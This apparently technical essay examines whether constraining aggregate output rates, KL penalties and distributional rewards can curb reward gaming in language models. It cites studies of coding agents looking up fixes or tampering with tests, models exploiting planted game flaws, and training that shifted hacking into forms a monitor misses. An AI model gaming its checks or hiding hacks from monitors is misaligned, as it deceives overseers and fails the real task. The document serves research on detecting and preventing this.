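# Constraining aggregate output statistics as a safeguard against reward gaming

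## What is being constrained, and what would count as success

Reward gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means earning a high measured reward without serving the reward's purpose. It can happen whenever a machine learning system trains on a score (the proxy reward) that only stands in for the quality its designers want (the true reward), because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it is legitimate. Most safeguards judge outputs one at a time. For example, a monitor flags a suspicious answer, and the trainers withhold its reward. Other safeguards hold a statistic of many outputs at a set value, such as the share of answers that show a certain behavior. No single output can satisfy or violate such an aggregate constraint.

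Coding agents supply some of the clearest current measurements of gaming. A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository, runs commands and edits files in a loop. In training, it earns its reward when a suite of tests passes. The agent can sometimes pass without solving the problem itself, for instance by looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) counted such cases for one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, on three variants of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. A monitor detected a shortcut in 37.76% of runs. Of all runs, 28.57% passed the tests with a detected shortcut, and another 40.22% passed without one.

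The gaming rate, the share of all outputs that game the reward, was 28.57%. The gaming fraction, the share of rewarded outputs that game the reward, was 28.57 / (28.57 + 40.22), or about 41.5%. If a model learns to solve more tasks honestly, its gaming fraction falls even if its gaming rate stays the same.

### How the reward acts on the model

A model in training is a policy, written π. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. The reference model, π_ref, has fixed weights and is usually the model that training started from.

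In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its score r(x, y) becomes the proxy reward. If training pushes too hard on that score, the policy can drift into repeated text, sudden changes of language or plain nonsense, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes. Trainers therefore usually subtract a cost for moving away from the reference model:

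maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The second line defines the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

Where an automatic check exists, trainers can do without the reward model. The verifier's reward is simply r = 1 if the output passes and r = 0 if it fails. A common method for this setting is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the rest of its group:

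A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes outputs with a positive A_i more likely and outputs with a negative A_i less likely. If seven of eight sampled outputs on a hard prompt fail honestly and the eighth passes by gaming, the gamed output gets A = 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. On an easy prompt where all eight pass, one of them by gaming, every A is zero, so the gamed output isn't reinforced. With a verifier and GRPO, training therefore reinforces gaming most strongly on prompts where honest success is rare.

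### Why anyone would constrain a rate

Some behaviors can look harmless in any single answer and become suspicious only when they recur across many. Agreeing with a user is often correct, a refusal may be prudent, and a hedge may be honest. But a model that agrees with nearly everybody, or hedges on nearly everything, has probably learned a behavior that its reward model scores highly.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company eventually traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward signal tended to score answers higher if they contained creature words. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. A filter on individual answers would have had little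 reason to reject any of them, since one goblin metaphor in one answer bothered nobody. Counting the word across all answers would have revealed the increase, and breaking the count down by personality would have pointed to the cause.

Designers have four main ways to write such a limit down.

- A KL anchor keeps the policy near the reference model on average over prompts: E_x[ KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] ≤ κ. In practice trainers mostly use the penalty form above instead of a hard budget κ.
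- A target proportion fixes how often a feature appears: E[φ(y)] = μ, where φ(y) is 1 if the output has the feature and 0 otherwise.
- A parity constraint equalizes a rate across groups: P(approve | group a) = P(approve | group b), with error rates or some other rate in place of approvals if the designer prefers.
- Calibration ties stated confidence to accuracy: P(correct | stated confidence p) = p, for every p.

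*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) gives a tidy illustration of where individual rules end and aggregate ones begin. Requiring E[φ] = 1 for "speaks about sports" binds every output, since a single exception would pull the average below 1. Requiring E[φ] = 0.5 for "mentions a female character" binds none of them. A designer can also replace the equality with a ceiling. *IR³* (2026) does this with an estimated gaming score, holding its expected value below a limit ε by means of a penalty that tightens whenever the average goes over. (How training can hit such targets is a separate matter from what the targets mean.)

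The KL anchor restrains all change, good and bad, while the other three constraints each target a specific behavior. Those three require somebody to decide what to count and what the right value is. For example, it is not obvious what share of answers should agree with the user. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a related criticism of constrained reinforcement learning in general. It argues that the approach shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

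### Two ways to meet the target and still lose

Suppose a training set has 900 ordinary prompts and 100 hard ones, and a model games 5% of its outputs on each kind. With one output per prompt, that makes 45 gamed outputs on ordinary prompts and 5 on hard ones, for a pooled rate of 5%. After training, the model games none of its outputs on ordinary prompts and half of those on hard ones, for a total of 50. The pooled rate is still 5%, so a constraint that holds it at 5% is fully satisfied even though gaming on hard prompts has increased tenfold.

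The pooled rate is a weighted average of the per-prompt rates, so a cap on it allows high rates on some prompts if low rates on others offset them. If a subset makes up a share w of all prompts, a pooled cap of c allows the gaming rate on that subset to reach c/w. With c = 5% and w = 10%, the limit is 50%, which is the rate in the example. For any subset smaller than 5% of the prompts, the same cap permits gaming every time.

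A KL anchor averaged over prompts does little better. Moving from 5% to 50% on a hard prompt requires a divergence of at least 0.83 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), and moving from 5% to zero on an ordinary prompt requires 0.05 nats. The average over all thousand prompts is about 0.13 nats. For comparison, sampling two outputs and keeping the one with the higher score produces a divergence of up to 0.19 nats.

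Real models do seem to game unevenly in this way. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave eight coding models and a Claude baseline twenty repair tasks from large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no network and no trace of the later fix. Nearly every model still went looking for the answer on some tasks. None did so when the task was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright header or to add a file-type label to an image format. Seven of the eight coding models did so on a much harder fix in the LLVM compiler project. Gui lists which kinds of attempt occurred over three runs per task but does not estimate rates, so the study supports the direction of the example but not its numbers.

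In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploitable flaws in text games and automatically recorded when a model used one. Twelve models hacked in 17.2% of trials on average, where a trial is three consecutive games and counts once if the model hacks in any of them. In separate tests on three puzzles, the rate rose with difficulty for most models, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Hack rates also varied by type of flaw. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average of the twelve, 8.5%, but that average understates how often it exploits bugs, because it never opened a hidden solution file but exploited bugs in the game code in 28% of trials.

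A gaming rate is hard to estimate from a few samples, which limits the obvious remedy of constraining each prompt's rate separately. If a model games a prompt 5% of the time, ten samples from that prompt will show no gaming with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Pooling samples across prompts makes the estimate usable, so designers usually compromise by constraining groups of prompts. The constraint's success then depends on whether those groups match where the gaming occurs.

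The other failure is that the measured rate of gaming can stay constant while the true rate rises. Suppose a detector has recall 0.9, meaning it catches 90% of gamed outputs, and raises no false alarms. If the model games 10% of outputs, the measured rate is 0.9 × 10% = 9%. Training then shifts the gaming into forms the detector often misses, so recall drops to 0.3 and true gaming rises to 30%. The measured rate is still 0.3 × 30% = 9%, but undetected gaming has risen from 1% to 21% of outputs.

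Something close to this has happened in a real training run. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its model of that name, describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning; Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces the figures. Hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that go with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the recall of a detector that relied on the model mentioning its hacks would have dropped from about 89% to 64%. If the solution features track the amount of hacking, such a detector would have shown a fall of roughly 10% while hacking rose by 26%.

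### Four outcomes, and the evidence that can separate them

When a constraint meets its target, at least four things may have happened. They can occur together.

| Outcome | True gaming | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | Falls, including on hard prompts and in every group | Holds up or improves on the reference model |
| Displacement to other cases | Falls on some prompts or groups, rises on others | Suffers where the gaming gathers |
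| Displacement into undetected forms | Stays level or rises outside the detector's reach | Stalls or falls while the proxy reward looks fine |
| Suppression of learning | Falls | No better than the reference model, or worse |

The last row is easy to mistake for success, because a model that learns nothing also doesn't learn to game. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed that tracks hacking and true reward separately, every intervention tried on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model pushed hacking below 20%. But true reward went to zero under the stricter of two prompt-based interventions and settled near 40% under the milder one, compared with about 78% when the hacks were filtered out of the earlier fine-tuning data. Laidlaw and colleagues encountered a less severe version of this problem with penalties on a policy's action probabilities, the kind RLHF uses. In some environments, they found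 it hard to tune the penalty to prevent hacking while still allowing real improvement.

A proof can establish what a constraint guarantees for every policy that meets the proof's assumptions. The two worked examples above are small proofs that fixing a pooled rate or a measured rate does not imply less gaming. For a positive result, Laidlaw and colleagues assume that proxy and true reward correlate on the behavior of a base policy. They then derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward when training includes a suitable penalty for leaving that behavior. They count a policy as reward hacking when optimizing such a proxy leaves its true reward below the base policy's. Because this definition uses average true reward, a policy could fall outside it while constantly gaming a small set of prompts. A proof also cannot establish whether the correlation holds in a particular training run.

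Controlled experiments can tell all four outcomes apart if the experimenters know the true reward and report it by prompt type, but such experiments are artificial. Roth and colleagues detect every use of the flaws they planted but nothing else, and they concede that a model may sometimes open a forbidden file out of curiosity.

Reports from production training have the scale and optimization pressure that testbeds lack, but the developer seldom knows the true reward and often measures success with the same instrument used in training. For example, when the Qwen Team penalized Qwen-Turbo runs that tripped its monitor, the share of runs with a detected shortcut fell from 37.76% to 1.31%, and the share that passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The reduction may well be real, but a pass counted as clean whenever the monitor flagged nothing, so a shift to shortcuts the monitor misses would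 also lower the first number and raise the second. The team had an AI reviewer search sampled runs for new tricks and add them to the monitor's list during training, which makes large-scale evasion less likely. An audit by a detector not used in training would be better evidence.

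## How training can set the rate of a behavior

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each output separately, so it can't directly specify that a behavior should appear in 5% of answers. Researchers have tried two solutions. One works out the full distribution of outputs that the finished model should have, then trains a model to imitate it. The other uses GRPO and rewards each sampled output according to how common its type is in the group.

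### From a target rate to a target distribution

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* starts from the distribution. A designer sets target averages for one or more features φ, known as moment constraints. Many distributions will meet the targets, including silly ones. A model could satisfy "half of all biographies describe women" by alternating between two biographies forever. The method therefore takes, among all distributions that meet the targets, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model a. That distribution is unique, and it has (or some version comes arbitrarily close to having) the form

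p(x) ∝ a(x) · exp(λ · φ(x))

with one number λ per feature. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

For a single yes-or-no feature, exp(λ) multiplies the odds of the feature, and outputs with the same value of the feature keep their relative probabilities. In the main experiment, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and the target was 50%. The odds must rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, so exp(λ) is 12.5 and λ is 2.53. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of 0.65 nats from the original model.

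The same arithmetic applies to gaming. Suppose 10% of outputs are gamed and flagged by a detector, 5% are gamed but undetected, and 85% are honest. Tilting the flagged share down to 1% multiplies the other shares by 1.1, so undetected gaming rises to 5.5% and total gaming falls from 15% to 6.5%. The tilt alone therefore causes hardly any displacement. Displacement becomes a problem when training also rewards gaming that the detector misses.

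The designer can find λ without training the language model. They sample a large batch from the original model and weight each sample by exp(λ · φ(x)). The weighted averages of the features estimate the rates that a given λ would produce, and gradient descent adjusts λ until these estimates match the targets. In the experiments, the search stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01, which for a single feature allows a miss of up to ten percentage points. That may be tolerable for a 50% target, but a 5% target would need a much tighter tolerance.

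The fitted formula gives the relative probability of any two complete texts but can't generate text word by word, so a second stage trains a policy that can. This stage samples texts from a proposal model q, initially the original model, and raises the policy's log-probability of each text x in proportion to P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the formula's unnormalized probability for x. Whenever the policy gets closer to the target distribution than q is, it replaces q. Updating q this way helps most with rare features, since the original model seldom produces examples of them to learn from.

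The trained model wrote about women roughly 36% of the time, a large improvement but still well short of 50%. Another run set four targets at once. Sports biographies fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business biographies from 10.9% to 10.2%, against a target of 10% for both. Art rose from about 10% to 31.6% and science from 1.5% to about 20%, against a target of 40% for both. Lowering a rate seems easier than raising one, which would suit a safeguard against gaming, but the business rate started close to its target.

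### What a fixed reward aims at

Maximizing a reward has a different goal. If every biography of a woman earns one point and nothing else counts, the best policy writes only about women. Adding a KL penalty changes the optimum, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove that it becomes

p(x) ∝ a(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

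This is the same tilted form, with r/β in place of λ · φ. RLHF with a KL penalty therefore also matches a distribution, but nobody picked that distribution. It follows from the reward and β, and β has no clear meaning as a target. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general.

Korbak and colleagues add that a reward computed on one text at a time cannot define a requirement such as "50% of texts". They are right, though training on such a reward with a KL penalty can still produce that rate. By the formula above, a bonus of 2.53β for each biography of a woman would give exactly 50%. But the designer has to know the starting rate to compute that bonus, and has to recompute it whenever another part of the reward shifts the rate.

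When distribution matching samples from the policy itself, it weights each text x by P(x)/π(x), which shrinks as the policy makes that text more likely. The average weight over the policy's outputs is always the same constant, so training cannot increase it, and the useful signal is how the weight differs between texts. Korbak and colleagues subtracted this constant from the weight, much as ordinary reinforcement learning subtracts an average reward. Their models then met the constraints better and trained more stably on small batches.

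A designer may also want a model to give answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. RLHF reward models usually assume that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. A policy that matches those preferences gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the standard KL penalty does not produce this policy, even with a perfect reward model.

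A model might be asked to choose between tea and coffee when 70% of people prefer tea. If the reference model already outputs "tea" 90% of the time and the KL penalty's weight, β, is 1, the KL-penalized optimum outputs "tea" 95% of the time. If the reference model is evenly split and β is 0.1, the optimum outputs "tea" 99.98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse.

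They then look for a regularizer R(π) that makes the optimum match the preferences. The conditions for an optimum give a differential equation whose solution is R(π) = −log π, plus terms that don't affect the result. The new objective is to maximize E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)], which is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy.

The plain form of this objective made the model's text far less natural. Perplexity measures how improbable each successive token is, and a low value generally means natural prose. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. A likely reason is that entropy rewards spreading probability over all strings of tokens, nearly all of which are nonsense. Xiao and colleagues fixed this by keeping the −log π term for meaningful responses and heavily penalizing the rest. The corrected version reduced the divergence from the reward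 model's preferences by 41% on OPT-1.3B and by 29% on Llama-2-7B.

Preference matching also reproduces the reward model's mistakes. If a flattering answer scores 2 points above an honest one, the matched policy gives the flattering answer 88% of the time. A policy trained with a KL penalty instead would give it practically 100% of the time, assuming β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

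### Crediting one output for a group's proportions

GRPO already samples a group of outputs for each prompt, so it can compare the group's proportions with a target directly. Scoring the group by its distance from the target and giving every output that score does not work, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves every output with an advantage of zero. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a gradient of zero at every step of a ten-step run with this method.

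They also tried to fix this by splitting 256 outputs into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores, but the median error on most of the training targets was the same at the end as at the start. A subgroup's score indicates that the mix of outputs was wrong, but not which outputs made it wrong.

Each output needs a reward of its own. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, derive one from any measure of the gap between the target shares P* and the model's shares P. An output in category z receives a reward equal to the rate at which the gap would shrink if category z became slightly more common. Three common measures give three rewards:

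| Measure of the gap | Reward for an output in category z |
|---|---|
| Squared L2 distance, ½ Σ (P − P*)² | P*(z) − P(z) |
| Forward KL, KL(P* ‖ P) | P*(z)/P(z) − 1 |
| Reverse KL, KL(P ‖ P*) | log P*(z) − log P(z) |

The L2 reward is the target share minus the observed share. When all categories have equal targets, it becomes the reward used in GAPO, a 2025 method by Anschel and colleagues for making outputs more varied. Arabi and colleagues' witness advantage is twice the L2 reward, except that each output is excluded from the count of its own category. The forward KL reward for a wanted category rises as the category becomes rarer. The reverse KL penalty for an unwanted category grows without limit as its target approaches zero, so Kulkarni and colleagues replace zero targets with small positive numbers.

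### One update by hand

Suppose the target for flagged outputs is 5%, and a detector flags 4 of the 16 outputs in a group. The observed shares are 25% flagged and 75% unflagged, against targets of 5% and 95%. Under the L2 reward, each flagged output gets 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20 and each unflagged output gets 0.95 − 0.75 = +0.20. GRPO subtracts the group mean of +0.10, which gives advantages of −0.30 for flagged outputs and +0.10 for unflagged ones.

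Now leave each output out of its own count. A flagged output sees 3 flagged outputs among the other 15, or 20%, so its reward is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. An unflagged output sees 11 unflagged among the other 15, or 73.3%, so its reward is +0.217. The mean is +0.125, and the centered advantages are −0.275 and +0.092. (The witness advantage doubles all of these numbers.)

| Reward | Flagged | Unflagged | Flagged, centered | Unflagged, centered |
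|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| L2, leaving each output out | −0.15 | +0.217 | −0.275 | +0.092 |
| Forward KL | −0.80 | +0.267 | −0.80 | +0.267 |
| Reverse KL | −1.61 | +0.236 | −1.38 | +0.461 |

All four rewards push in the same direction, but with different strengths. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, as its original version does, every row becomes −1.73 and +0.58. The choice of divergence then makes no difference to the update, provided there are only two categories and no other reward.

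The size of the push matters when the target is small. Arabi and colleagues, who skip the division, tested a reward that kept only the sign of each output's mismatch. They calculated that, with groups of 64, an outcome with a 0.1% target would keep gaining probability until it reached about 1.1%. In training, the sign-only reward did about as well as the full one on most targets but failed on those with many rare outcomes.

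If the flagged behavior is gaming itself, an equality target also starts to encourage gaming once the observed rate drops below 5%, because the L2 reward for a flagged output then turns positive. A cap on expected cost avoids this because it only pushes the rate down.

### Why small groups miss a small target

Suppose the model already flags exactly 5% of the time. A group of 16 outputs then has a 44% chance of containing no flagged output. Every output in such a group has the same L2 reward, −0.05. Without centering, this negative reward would nudge the model away from those outputs and toward flagging. Centering turns the rewards into zeros, so these groups no longer push the rate up, while the groups that push it down still count.

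Counting an output toward its own category's share makes this worse. If exactly one output in 16 is flagged, the observed share is 6.25% and training pushes the behavior down. If that output is left out of the count, the share among the other 15 is zero, so training pushes the behavior up instead.

Arabi and colleagues calculate the final rate that the expected update leads to, assuming the model can represent any distribution and training uses no KL penalty. For a 5% target and groups of 16, their formulas give a final rate of about 1.8% when each output is left out of its own count, and 0% when it is included. With groups of 64, the rates are 4.3% and 3.5%. If the behavior is gaming, a designer might welcome this shortfall. If it is refusing, hedging or disagreeing with the user, which a good model should sometimes do, the same error could eliminate it.

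*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traces the bias to how GRPO handles rewards that depend on the group. Each output affects its own reward and the rewards of the other outputs. The true gradient gives the second effect a weight of +1, but GRPO subtracts the group mean, which changes the weight to −1/(G − 1), where G is the group size. An output therefore gains by lowering the rewards of the others.

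Team-GRPO corrects this by crediting each output with the change it makes to the group's mean reward. For the leave-one-out L2 reward, this is equivalent in expectation to multiplying the observed share by (G − 1)/(G − 2). In the example above, that factor is only 15/14, but it moves the expected final rate from 1.8% back to 5%. With two outputs per prompt, the counts cancel entirely, so no factor works and the model drifts to the most common target category.

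Gao and colleagues tested that last prediction with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the proportion of people in different countries who gave each answer. With two samples per question, using GRPO to train the model to match these proportions raised its squared error from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Training with Team-GRPO instead lowered the error to 0.08.

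The KL rewards are also biased, because they are curved functions of an estimated share, and the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) show in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* that this bias is of order 1/G. They construct unbiased estimators for polynomial rewards, and for KL they use a polynomial approximation that reduces the bias to order 1/G².

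### How close trained models come

Kulkarni and colleagues tested MaD-RL on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with five categories in every task. In two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, the category was the language of the solution (English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French). In CodeContests, a set of programming problems, it was the programming language (Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript). One target gave each category 20%. The other, "peaked", target excluded English and Chinese in mathematics and Python and C++ in programming, and gave the remaining three categories a third each. The base model almost always used English or Python, so the researchers first taught it to use all five categories through supervised fine-tuning.

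Training then combined the distributional reward, weighted at between 10% and 45%, with a reward for correct answers. Each group had 16 outputs, and the prompts in the final evaluation did not ask for any particular language. Kulkarni and colleagues measured fit by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats. On the uniform target, the median divergence was below 0.005 on GSM8K and below 0.008 on MATH for every reward. The rewards differed more on the peaked target, where reverse KL reached about 0.006 on all three datasets, while L2 ended at 0.022 on GSM8K, 0.029 on MATH and 0.095 on CodeContests.

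The MaD-RL results are decent evidence that a rate can hold despite some pressure from a task reward. Training on correctness alone moved the same starting models to mostly Chinese on GSM8K, mostly Spanish on MATH and mostly Python on CodeContests. Every MaD-RL run with a uniform target stayed closer to an even split than the best correctness-only run.

Median accuracy with MaD-RL was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. On CodeContests, for example, it ranged from 31.7% to 35.2%, compared with 37.9% for correctness-only training. Part of the loss presumably comes from the targets, which move answers into languages the model handles less well. The experiment can't isolate that part because each model also chose which problems to answer in which language. Compared with the supervised starting point, accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher.

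Some runs also lost a category they were supposed to keep, with its share falling below 2%. Once every output in a group belongs to the same category, the distributional reward is constant and centering removes it, so nothing in the reward brings the missing category back. The finite-group bias toward common categories may contribute, but these targets are a poor test of it because both are even splits over the permitted categories, and the formulas of Arabi and colleagues show that the bias cancels for an even split. The bias would affect a 5% target much more.

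Arabi and colleagues tested small targets with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. When prompted to simulate a coin flip with a 0.005 chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Training with the witness advantage lowered this to 0.041, still about eight times the target. Across most of the training targets, training removed 79% of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show, and across five kinds of distribution absent from training it removed 36%. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Supervised training on the exact probabilities fitted the training targets better, but it lowered scores by 10 points on a knowledge test and 23 on an instruction-following test.

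MaD-RL and the witness study show that training can set the rate of a behavior, but they do not test whether it can reduce gaming. Their categories are languages and coin faces, which a simple program can identify and which the model would gain nothing by disguising. If training instead rewarded the model for lowering the share of outputs that a gaming detector flags, it would also reward gaming that the detector misses.

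### Counting per prompt or across prompts

MaD-RL's experiments calculated the observed share from the outputs for one prompt. Kulkarni and colleagues also describe a pooled version, which counts across a whole batch of prompts and otherwise leaves the L2 reward unchanged. Whether the constraint can detect gaming that has moved to hard prompts depends on which version is used.

The model described earlier games half of its outputs on hard prompts and none on ordinary ones, so its pooled rate is 5%. With a 5% target, pooled counting gives every output a distributional reward of zero because the target is already met. Per-prompt counting gives a flagged output on a hard prompt a reward of 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45 and an unflagged one +0.45, so it pushes strongly against the gaming.

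Another, deeper weakness of pooled counting is that every flagged output in the batch gets the same distributional reward, whichever prompt it answers. This works like applying the same penalty for gaming on every prompt, so training removes gaming where it adds less reward than the penalty takes away and leaves it where it adds more. With a verifier, the gaming that remains is usually on the hard prompts.

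Per-prompt counting relies on small, noisy samples. It also applies the same proportion to every prompt unless the designer sets a target for each one, and a uniform proportion is wrong for many behaviors. A model that refuses 5% of requests should refuse the dangerous ones, rather than refuse every prompt 5% of the time. MaD-RL allows a different target for each prompt, but all of its experiments use the same target for every prompt.

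When all 16 outputs for a prompt game the reward, the constraint has no effect under either way of counting. The outputs all have the same distributional reward, so centering sets it to zero.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, some of which contain a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The target for each question is the rate at which the model chooses that answer without the cue, so nobody has to decide how often a model should agree with a user. If the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, outputs that pick it each get a reward of −0.21 and the rest each get +0.14. The experiments used 128 samples per version of a question, which keeps the finite-group bias small.

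They compared rate matching with an older method that trains the model to reproduce, word for word, the response it gave without the cue. Both methods reduced cue-following on the kind of cue used in training, but the older method reduced it more. On five other kinds of cue, rate matching did as well as the older method with Llama 3.1 8B and better with GPT OSS 20B, where the older method produced no significant improvement on average.

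The study also checked whether the models concealed the cue's influence. When the cue changed an answer, both models were much less likely to mention it after training with the older method. Rate matching mostly avoided this because its reward depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning. The exception was GPT OSS 20B, which mentioned the training cue significantly less often after rate matching.

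Of these experiments, this one is the closest to reward gaming, since reward models can overrate agreement with the user. It also measures switching question by question, so opposite switches on different questions can't cancel out. But the experiment didn't reward the model for agreeing, so we can't tell from it whether rate matching would still work if agreeing were rewarded.

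## What has been proved about KL penalties

A safeguard against gaming has to work when gaming increases the model's reward. Much of what the KL penalty does in that case follows from algebra, at least for a fully optimized policy.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The tilted formula given earlier for the KL-penalized optimum has a short proof. For a single prompt x, write it as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

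Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into the KL-penalized objective, and it becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof, assuming that the reference model assigns every output a nonzero probability and that the reward has an upper limit, which keeps Z finite.

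*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.2 has the same effect as counting that evidence five times.

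On this reading, the penalty keeps the model's outputs varied. Without it, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward were perfect. But Bayes' rule applies in the same way whether or not the evidence is sound, so the reward model's mistakes also carry over into the posterior.

### Equal rewards keep their odds

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another cancels Z:

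π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If the two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their odds don't change. A gamed answer that fools the verifier earns the same reward as a correct one, so on each prompt the gaming fraction stays at the reference model's value for every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) compares this kind of training to a filter, because it makes the model pass more often without changing the mix of outputs that pass.

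Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, games the reward 5% of the time and fails 75% of the time. Correct and gamed answers earn 1, failures earn 0, and β is 0.2. The weight of every correct or gamed answer is then multiplied by e⁵, or about 148.

| | Correct | Gamed | Other | Gaming fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Optimum, gamed answers earn 1 | 78.4% | 19.6% | 2.0% | 20% |
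| Optimum, gamed answers earn 1.2 | 58.7% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 40.5% |

With equal rewards, the gaming rate almost quadruples while the gaming fraction stays the same. A larger β would keep the gaming rate closer to 5%, but it would also reduce the rate of correct answers by the same proportion. No value of β brings the gaming rate below the reference model's.

The last row shows that the invariance fails when gamed and correct answers earn different rewards. At β = 0.2, a bonus of 0.2 for gamed answers multiplies their odds against correct ones by e. At β = 0.05, the same bonus would multiply those odds by e⁴ and raise the gaming fraction to 93%. Reward models rarely give two different answers exactly the same score, so the invariance applies mainly to verifiers. Conversely, if a monitor subtracted 0.2 from the reward of gamed answers, the gaming fraction at β = 0.2 would fall to 8.4%.

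On each prompt, the gamed share of passing answers stays the same at the optimum, but the share pooled across prompts can change. For example, a reference model might answer an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and never game it, and answer a hard prompt correctly 1% of the time and game it 4% of the time. Gamed answers then make up 4.2% of all passing answers. At the optimum for β = 0.2, the easy prompt's pass rate can barely rise, but the hard prompt's rises from 5% to 89%, so gamed answers make up 38% of all passing answers. Li and colleagues found a smaller shift of this kind, 5.7 percentage points, when they computed the exact optimum for their own test environment.

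The same formula applies when the verifier makes random mistakes, with the average reward in place of r. Suppose half of a model's outputs are bad, and the verifier accepts 90% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. The average rewards differ by 0.5, so at β = 0.2, 7.6% of the optimal policy's outputs are still bad. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that without a KL penalty, training drives the bad share to zero if the verifier accepts good outputs more often than bad ones, and to one if it accepts bad outputs more often. With the penalty, the bad share settles at a stable level in between. This limits the damage from a verifier that favors bad outputs, but it also preserves some errors that training with a better verifier would otherwise have removed.

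All of this describes the optimum, which a trained model may not reach. Dymetman illustrates one obstacle with a tiny model that generates sequences of three tokens, each depending only on the token before it. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The model cannot guarantee a match without giving up variety. At β = 0.1, gradient ascent from the reference model put 97% of the probability on one sequence, although nine would have passed. A small β can cause this kind of collapse even in a model that can represent the ideal distribution. If the model collapses onto a gamed answer, the gaming fraction on that prompt goes to 100%.

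*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* traces part of the problem to the optimum itself, which tends to concentrate its probability when rewards are equal and the penalty is weak. This is consistent with the formula, under which an answer that the reference model prefers 100 to 1 over an equally rewarded one stays 100 times as likely. Li and colleagues also found that trained models depart from the inherited gaming fraction because prompts share parameters.

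### Rare acts cost little

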